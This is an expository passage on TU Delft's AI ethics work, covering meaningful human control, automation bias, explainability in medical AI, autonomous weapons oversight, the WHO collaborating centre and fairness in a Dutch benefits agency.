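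The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement lies somewhere between the two ideas. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, disregard its output and stop it. This resembles part of the tracing condition and requires much more than a button. However, the article mainly covers supervision during use, whereas the Delft conditions also apply to legislators, designers and the physical environment. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not settle the debate that produced the concept.

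Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper by three Delft researchers (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), examines this problem. It cites a flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% followed its advice, although other instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

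The three researchers distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people do not look at the available evidence against the machine's advice, which may amount to negligence. In the strong form, they have considered that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Their main example of the strong form is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38.

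Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias defeats the purpose of having a human in the loop, which is to have someone judge the case at hand. An overseer who says "I had evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has explained why they trust the system without giving a reason specific to this patient or target. The researchers consider the resulting error more troubling than the same error by a machine that someone had openly authorised to decide alone.

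The pathology experiment supports this less clearly than the researchers suggest. They count only the 38 harmful changes as bias, but the experts did the same thing in the 29 helpful ones and could not know in advance which changes would help. The researchers agree that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably outperforms people. An overseer therefore needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and general advice to be sceptical won't provide that.

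Two proposed remedies slow the user down. "Reflection machines" prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, and "defeaters" warn them that a particular output may be unreliable. Both take time, so they suit a hospital or benefits office better than an air-defence crew with seconds to respond.

### Four properties and a hiring system

Critics, including the engineer Mary Cummings, have called meaningful human control ill-defined. Engineers and philosophers in Delft's AiTech programme, including Jonker and van den Hoven, tried to make it more usable. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have. They chose these by discussing what would satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, and illustrated them with invented cases.

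In one of the cases, job applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. An algorithm scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice as signs of traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on videos of current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists who goes through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation. The employer wants to save money and believes the software will discriminate less than people do.

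An AI system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle can work, such as certain roads and weather. The AiTech group adds the conditions in which a system ought to work. For example, an employer considering software that interprets job applicants' faces may want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants may care about how they present themselves, which the software makes difficult. The employer has to settle such conflicts before using the system, and may have to conclude that AI is unacceptable for this purpose.

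People and software also need *compatible representations* of the task, which here depends on what "competence" means. An applicant may think teamwork means helping colleagues, while the algorithm has learned whatever went with good reviews in the past. If managers used to reward self-promotion, the software may count that as teamwork.

The group's third property is that people have the *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility. Their ability must be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. The hiring manager has the authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to employ. But a manager who sees only unexplained scores cannot tell a good rejection from a bad one, and one who merely signs off the list does not try. The manager's ability is then smaller than their authority, and calling them "responsible" in a policy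 document would only make them a scapegoat. The employer could correct this by giving managers explanations of the scores and time to assess applicants themselves.

Finally, there should be *explicit links* between what the software does and what people decided. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that they are morally responsible for its effects. It should also be possible to trace an applicant's rejection back to the decisions that led to it, including the choice of training videos. This requires records of those decisions, and the group recommends values hierarchies, among other tools, for keeping them. The same requirement would be hard to meet for agents built on language models. They can take many steps on a single instruction, and a record of the instruction would not explain the step that caused the harm.

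The four properties partly address the criticism that meaningful human control is vague, since they show where the hiring system is defective and who could repair it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that a system might have all four and still not be fully under meaningful human control, and they do not say how much of each is enough. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and that its unclear scope hinders its use in legislation.

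### Automated driving

Work on automated driving has gone furthest in turning the theory of meaningful human control into something engineers can measure. Calvert (2025), a Delft traffic researcher who did much of this work, reviews it in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio began by placing human reasons on a scale of proximity to the car's behaviour. A driver's reason for braking now is close, while society's wish for safe roads is distant. A car might respond well to one and badly to the other, so designers have to consider both.

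Calvert and colleagues later added the vehicle and its surroundings to the scale. They also developed a "cascade model" for the tracing condition. The model assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score. Engineers can use such scores to compare designs, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

The hardest case is a car that drives itself but requires the driver to take over when asked. The driver always has full authority over the car, but may lose track of the traffic after an hour with nothing to do, and may lose some skill over the years. By the AiTech rule, the driver's authority then exceeds their ability, and holding them responsible for a crash would be unfair. A louder alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to react. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend using psychological research to find out what drivers can do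 in this position, and then changing training and driving licences accordingly. Calvert adds that regulators and manufacturers can also exert control by updating the rules and the vehicles as they learn from experience.

### Weapons research with the Dutch armed forces

The 2018 paper takes a position between two views on autonomous weapons. Some lawyers and ethicists hold that a human must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Another view is that NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient, because a commander who follows them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure cannot guarantee that commanders understand the weapon. Before using it, a commander would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, and the risk that the enemy might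 take it over. They conclude that a weapon that could start attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control with the technology of the time. They do not rule out such control for future weapons in restricted operations.

Ilse Verdiesen, a lieutenant colonel in the Dutch army, prefers "human oversight" to "meaningful human control" in her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which Santoni de Sio co-supervised. To engineers and soldiers, control means being able to cause or prevent an outcome, and nobody can do that once they have launched a weapon they cannot recall. Her framework therefore relies on what people do before and after the attack. It covers the technology, the people who use it and the institutions that hold them to account.

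She tested part of this approach in a small study of how experts judge such weapons. Of the 33 experts she invited, 14 took part and 12 gave usable results. They read about an autonomous aircraft protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and ranked what it could do if it detected armed people behind a rock. They then discussed the values at stake online and ranked the options again. Both times they preferred that the aircraft only warn the soldiers, followed by the options in which it asks permission to fire. They ranked firing automatically below those. The only change after the discussion was that two versions of automatic firing swapped places.

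Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes people's views of what is acceptable, but one reversal among 12 people, without a comparison group, is weak evidence for this. The disagreements were more informative. In two of the options, the aircraft identified its targets by facial recognition with 99% confidence. Military participants thought this made the system more reliable, while a computer-vision expert considered 99% too uncertain. If a commander and an engineer interpret the same number so differently, showing it on a screen will not give them the shared understanding that the AiTech group asks for.

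Verdiesen also simulated the checks before and after a drone flight. Before take-off, the planners set limits, such as staying inside the area of operation and avoiding a restricted zone. Afterwards, they compare the flight path with those limits and report any violation. This requires no understanding of the drone's software, and nobody monitors the drone in flight. The simulated drone was an unarmed surveillance aircraft because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon, and Verdiesen calls the result a "toy example". It shows that people can check a flight path against preset limits, but it is much harder to check whether a strike was proportionate, and a report afterwards cannot undo the strike.

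TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Ministry of Defence welcomed the thesis as a contribution to the national and international debate. The Digital Ethics Centre has its own project with the ministry on how to maintain meaningful control over autonomous systems and which other values the ministry should protect when it uses AI. TU Delft's *Applied Projects* page lists this project as work for a new doctoral student. In a thesis at Radboud University, Schipper (2025) used three policy documents and interviews with eleven people from the Dutch army's operational, legal and technical sides to examine whether Verdiesen's framework would suit the army. Schipper considered it a strong theoretical model but noted that nobody had tested its effectiveness in a military setting.

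## Medical AI, public agencies and the WHO role

### Relying on a system nobody can explain

Suppose an algorithm on a neonatal ward flags a premature baby with no symptoms as likely to develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Antibiotics might prevent the infection, but they have side effects and the baby may never need them. Neither the doctor nor the algorithm's makers can see how it reached its result, because it performs too many calculations to follow and the individual steps mean nothing to a human reader. Delft's philosophers disagree about what the doctor needs in order to rely on the prediction.

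Juan Durán thinks a doctor can justifiably believe a medical algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. His view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They first criticize the usual remedy for opacity, a second program that shows which factors influenced the first one's output, for instance as a heat map or a decision tree. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the display accurately represents how the first program works, and if the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem with it.

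That counts against the view that a convincing display is sufficient. Displays still have value, since testers can check an explanatory program like any other instrument. Durán and Jongsma seem to agree, because they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

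What the doctor needs instead is evidence from outside the algorithm. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts this evidence into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, the handling of data and validation. For the sepsis algorithm, a hospital would compare past warnings with what happened to the babies.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the builders drew on sound medical knowledge and on people who understand the disease, or merely looked for patterns in whatever data they had.
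- **The social construction of reliability** is the scrutiny that other researchers, doctors and the public give the algorithm through debate, testing and replication.

Durán argues that accuracy alone is insufficient, using the example of a neural network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. It sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still holds that no one should believe its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about either.

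A system can also pass the technical and scientific tests and still mislead doctors. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The data supported this, but they reflected the different care that these patients receive. Doctors had assumed that the model compared patients who were treated alike, and sending asthma patients home on its advice could have endangered them. Durán sees this as a reason to include scrutiny by the people who use a system. He adds that a system can be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology often disagreed with clinicians in South Korea and Denmark, so a neonatal ward should not assume that a sepsis algorithm tested elsewhere will work on its own patients.

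Durán admits that he has not said how to weigh the types of evidence or what to do when they conflict. This gap matters most when doctor and algorithm disagree. Reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer can depend on the level at which they are compared. On the neonatal ward, for example, the algorithm might do better than the doctor across all premature babies but worse on the very smallest. For one of the smallest babies, the overall comparison is the wrong one to use, and there may be too few such babies to make a better one.

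Even a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of sepsis in newborns. Doctors who accept the same prediction and want to keep the baby safe may still act differently. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms to avoid exposing a healthy baby to side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting, and that doctors must still deliberate and talk to patients or their families. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

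### Why accuracy is not enough

Buijsman, the centre's managing director, asks whether a hospital may use the algorithm rather than whether the doctor may believe it. In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), he groups Durán and Jongsma with philosophers who think a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. The grouping is a little unfair, since Durán and Jongsma explicitly deny that reliability justifies every use, but his main argument does not depend on it. He argues that even if only results matter, an accurate algorithm may not produce good ones once people have to work with it.

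Some of his evidence concerns people who ignore good advice. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those helped by an AI system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it.

Some people pay less attention when a system is more accurate. In a study of 181 professional recruiters assessing 44 job candidates, those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75%. They also spent less time and made fewer clicks. A hospital that replaced its sepsis algorithm with a more accurate one could therefore get worse decisions. However, neither this experiment nor the one with hotel reviews involved doctors, and a neonatologist may have more reason to stay alert than the participants did.

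It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that in several experiments, people who saw the usual kinds of explanation, such as scores for the importance of each factor, relied on the system no more wisely than before. He argues that these displays explained nothing, because the participants could not predict the system's outputs any better. A few studies with explanations tailored to the task did reduce overreliance. His argument is plausible, but it makes the case for explanations harder to refute, since one can always say that an unsuccessful explanation was not a real one.

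Buijsman has an independent standard for what counts as a real explanation. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) takes from the philosophy of science the idea that an explanation is a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases. A heat map over a baby's chart doesn't meet this standard. A rule such as "the alarm sounds when the heart rate becomes irregular and the temperature is unstable, and would not have sounded if either were normal" would meet it, if it were true of the algorithm. One explanation is deeper than another if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. For example, "signs of infection" is more abstract than a list of readings, and more useful to a doctor.

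Explanations also help people correct mistakes. Parents who object to a decision may accept all the data but dispute the reasoning, which they cannot do if nobody knows what the reasoning was. Buijsman adds arguments that do not depend on results, such as Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to pursue their own interests within a system of rules and to hold others to account. Publishing the system's aims and error rates would help parents challenge its use in general, but not a particular decision about their child.

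A strict requirement to explain the algorithm would keep the most advanced systems out of hospitals, since no one can yet explain them properly. Buijsman instead requires only that people be able to explain the decision. He recommends a different kind of sepsis system, which researchers designed with clinicians in 2024. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, but does not indicate whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor orders and interprets the tests, and can explain the diagnosis from their results alone.

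Having the algorithm suggest tests while the doctor explains the decision is a practical compromise that would reduce the temptation to copy the machine's answer. But the doctor's explanation covers only the tests that were run. If the algorithm never suggests the test that would have revealed an infection, it has a large influence on the decision that nobody sees. Buijsman notes that the arrangement also assumes clinicians stay skilled at choosing tests, even though they would practise this less.

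He also concedes that the argument from results no longer counts against an opaque system if it does produce better results despite these difficulties. Much of his disagreement with Durán is then about what to measure. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) narrows the disagreement further by extending computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI. It treats complementarity, roughly when a team does better than either the person or the machine alone, as one sign that the team's output is reliable. A hospital that followed this advice would test how well doctors perform when using the sepsis algorithm, as well as testing the algorithm alone. That would answer Buijsman's worry about reliance, but it would not give the parents the reason they demand.

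### When a score outweighs a patient's word

Giorgia Pozzi, who also worked at Delft, examines what happens to the patient's own knowledge. Her paper *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) describes an American patient, Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still unwell. Software called NarxCare had given her a high risk score for opioid misuse, and pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but she could not get anyone to act on that.

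Pozzi argues that Kathryn, besides going without treatment, suffered "testimonial injustice". The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this term for cases in which listeners give someone too little credibility because of prejudice, as when doctors take women's pain less seriously than men's. Pozzi thinks doctors treat the risk score as a marker of trustworthiness, much as people once treated being a gentleman. The score is hard to challenge because the company will not disclose which factors it uses or how it weighs them. Doctors also have a reason to follow the score, since they can face legal action if the authorities label them overprescribers. In one study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records unless the condition was acute and verifiable.

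The same thing could happen on the neonatal ward. Suppose the sepsis algorithm gives a baby a low risk score, but his mother says he is feeding badly and seems limp. If the doctor dismisses her because of the score, she is excluded from a decision about her child, and the doctor loses information that may not have been among the algorithm's inputs.

This may not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because the doctor may have no prejudice against the mother. Pozzi would have to reply that the prejudice is in the score. That is more convincing for opioid scores, which sort people by features such as how many doctors they have seen, than for a score based on a baby's heart rate. Pozzi also accepts that doctors may disbelieve a patient when they have valid reasons. In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns says the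 prescriber has to balance the patient's credibility against the score. To do that, the prescriber has to know how good the score is as evidence about this patient. A score shown on its own includes none of Durán's kinds of evidence, which could help here even if the company kept its formula secret.

### The healthcare lab

In June 2023 Delft and the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam opened the Responsible and Ethical AI in Healthcare Lab (REAiHL) to work on such problems in a hospital. Michel van Genderen, an intensive-care doctor at Erasmus MC, initiated the lab, which also includes the software company SAS. According to TU Delft (2023), the hospital chooses the problems and would use the resulting models, while Delft contributes experience in turning values into design requirements and helps test whether a model benefits patients. Five doctoral students work with nurses, doctors, data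 scientists and ethicists.

The lab starts from the six principles that the WHO published in 2021. Under these principles, AI for health should protect autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; be transparent and intelligible; have someone responsible for it; be inclusive and fair; and be responsive and sustainable. A hospital cannot test a model against these principles as they stand. Buijsman said at the launch that it is often not self-evident what fairness means for an AI model or how to guarantee it. A sepsis algorithm could have the same overall accuracy for every group of babies and still miss more infections in one group, so the lab would have to decide which errors to compare before writing a requirement.

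The lab planned to start with intensive care and then develop a framework for the whole hospital. One of its first questions was whether a model could help doctors safely send patients home a few days earlier after surgery. Both the hospital, which wants to free beds, and most patients would welcome this. The ethical work is to decide how much risk of readmission is acceptable and who is accountable for it.

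Van Genderen and Buijsman seem to disagree partly about explanations. Buijsman cites a 2024 paper that van Genderen co-wrote, on the downsides of hesitating to use AI in intensive care, as an example of the view that doctors should perhaps use opaque systems in high-risk settings. The disagreement is useful in a lab of this kind because delay can also harm patients.

TU Delft's announcement describes plans and reports no clinical results. It says that fewer than 2% of AI studies reach the clinic and that the researchers expect their guidelines to raise the impact of such models. Wider use would not by itself show that care had improved. A convincing test would compare patients whose doctors used a model developed under the guidelines with similar patients whose doctors did not, and the lab appears to have published no such trial.

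SAS has an interest in the outcome because it sells the kind of software that hospitals need to build and run such models. The lab's guidelines may still be sound, and the company's engineers may know which requirements are feasible. But that interest is a reason for outsiders to check whether the guidelines favour particular products, and for the lab to publish its failures. Buijsman and van Genderen also lead a wider Convergence Centre on Responsible AI in Healthcare with Evert Stamhuis of Erasmus University, according to the Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025).

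### What the WHO designation means

Van den Hoven began working for the WHO before the centre existed. He belonged to the expert group behind the 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, which contains the six principles. *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), published by Mondai, Delft's AI meeting place, credits him with "critical contributions" to that guidance and to a later document on large multimodal models, which work with images and sound as well as text. Both were group efforts, and outsiders cannot tell which passages are his.

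On 6 March 2025 the centre held a ceremony for its designation as a WHO collaborating centre. The WHO describes it as the first such centre on AI for health governance. The arrangement dates back to 1949, when the World Health Assembly decided that the WHO should use the expertise of existing institutions and not create its own research institutes. WHO (2026) counts more than 800 collaborating centres, which supply research, training, laboratory services and technical advice.

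A collaborating centre carries out work agreed with the WHO but remains part of its university. It cannot issue guidance in the WHO's name, approve medical software or tell a government what to do. The WHO's own guidance on AI does not bind its member states either. The designation gives Delft access to officials and other experts and shows that the WHO values its expertise, but it is not evidence that the centre's methods work in hospitals.

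An online workshop on 29 January 2026 shows what the role involves. The centre brought together about 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and policy, as an official preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit in India. Many people, especially the young, now turn to general chatbots for emotional support, although nobody designed or tested these for the purpose. The participants made three recommendations, which WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) summarises:

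1. Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all such tools, not only those sold for mental health.
2. Impact assessments and monitoring should include mental health, from short-term symptoms to long-term effects such as emotional dependence.
3. Developers should design tools for mental health support together with mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people.

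The most important feature of the first recommendation is its wide scope. Holly Coole of the British medicines regulator told the workshop that regulators need a global consensus on when a digital tool counts as a medical device. In Britain this depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose and claims, though the regulator also considers how people use the product. If it didn't consider use, a company could avoid scrutiny by calling its chatbot a general assistant, even if many depressed teenagers confided in it.

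The recommendations are still far from being requirements that an engineer could check. Caroline Figueroa, the Delft researcher behind the social media study described earlier, said that the field urgently needs agreed ways of referring people in a crisis, consensus on which outcomes to measure, and clear accountability. Claudi Bockting, a clinical psychologist in Amsterdam, called for independent funding to test the effects of chatbots. Until someone does that work, a developer who wants to follow the second recommendation will not know what level of emotional dependence should count as a failure. The organisers intend the results to feed into a roadmap for bodies such as the WHO.

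The WHO is setting up a Consortium of Collaborating Centres on AI for Health, with institutions from all six of its regions, to help member states adopt AI responsibly. Candidate members met at TU Delft from 17 to 19 March 2026 and agreed on shared priorities and initial ways of working together. The wider membership could correct a weakness of the Delft approach, which is that a values hierarchy drawn up in Rotterdam may not suit a clinic with different patients, laws and equipment.

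In November 2026 the 53 member states of the WHO's European region unanimously adopted their first common roadmap for AI in healthcare, according to ICT&health's *WHO-landen bereiken akkoord over routekaart voor AI in de zorg* (2026). There is no evidence so far that the Delft centre shaped it.

### Advice to governments: UWV and the European Union

Since 2022, van den Hoven has chaired the data ethics committee of UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. UWV has to decide which files to check for errors or fraud. An algorithm can help, but it can also flag people who have done nothing wrong, as the childcare-benefit scandal showed.

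Fairness is difficult here even with honest officials and good data. For example, one group of 1,000 claimants might make 100 incorrect claims and another group of the same size might make 50. Suppose an algorithm finds 80% of the incorrect claims in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group have made an incorrect claim. These two rates are equal across the groups, but the algorithm flags 80 of the 900 people with correct claims in the first group, or 8.9%, and only 40 of the 950 in the second, or 4.2%. Because the groups differ in their rates of incorrect claims, no imperfect algorithm of this kind can equalise all three rates, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most.

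The Delft philosopher Bauke Wielinga argues that statistics cannot settle this choice and draws on Walzer's spheres of justice, which van den Hoven had applied to privacy. A job interview is an opportunity, whereas a fraud investigation is a burden that can leave a family without income, so the two call for different standards of fairness. One could conclude that a benefits agency should care most about the 8.9% and the 4.2%, even if that means catching less fraud. Walzer's theory makes the reasons for such a choice explicit, but it does not give the exact rate of false suspicion an agency may accept.

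The UWV committee's effect is much harder to judge. In 2023 the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that UWV had for years unlawfully used data about visitors to its website, including their IP addresses, to look for people who drew unemployment benefit while abroad. The practice began before the committee existed, so it is a reason to have a committee rather than evidence that this one failed. The committee cannot be credited with ending the practice either. It can warn UWV, but the agency's managers decide, so outsiders would need to see both the advice and the response to judge the committee's effect.

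Van den Hoven's influence is easier to trace in European policy. He was a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and served as rapporteur for its statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems in March 2018. The group put the word in quotation marks because it held that only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense. It endorsed meaningful human control and proposed nine principles, based on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights:

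- human dignity
- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- the rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

A month later the Commission announced that it would draw up ethics guidelines for AI that built on the statement. The expert group that wrote those guidelines in 2019 acknowledged the nine principles and reduced them to four, along with seven requirements that were more practical, beginning with human agency and oversight. The preamble to the EU AI Act of 2024 refers to the seven requirements. These documents link the statement to the law, but many other people and institutions contributed, and several of the principles were already in the Charter. The binding rules, such as the duty of human oversight, also resulted from years of negotiation between governments and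 the European Parliament.
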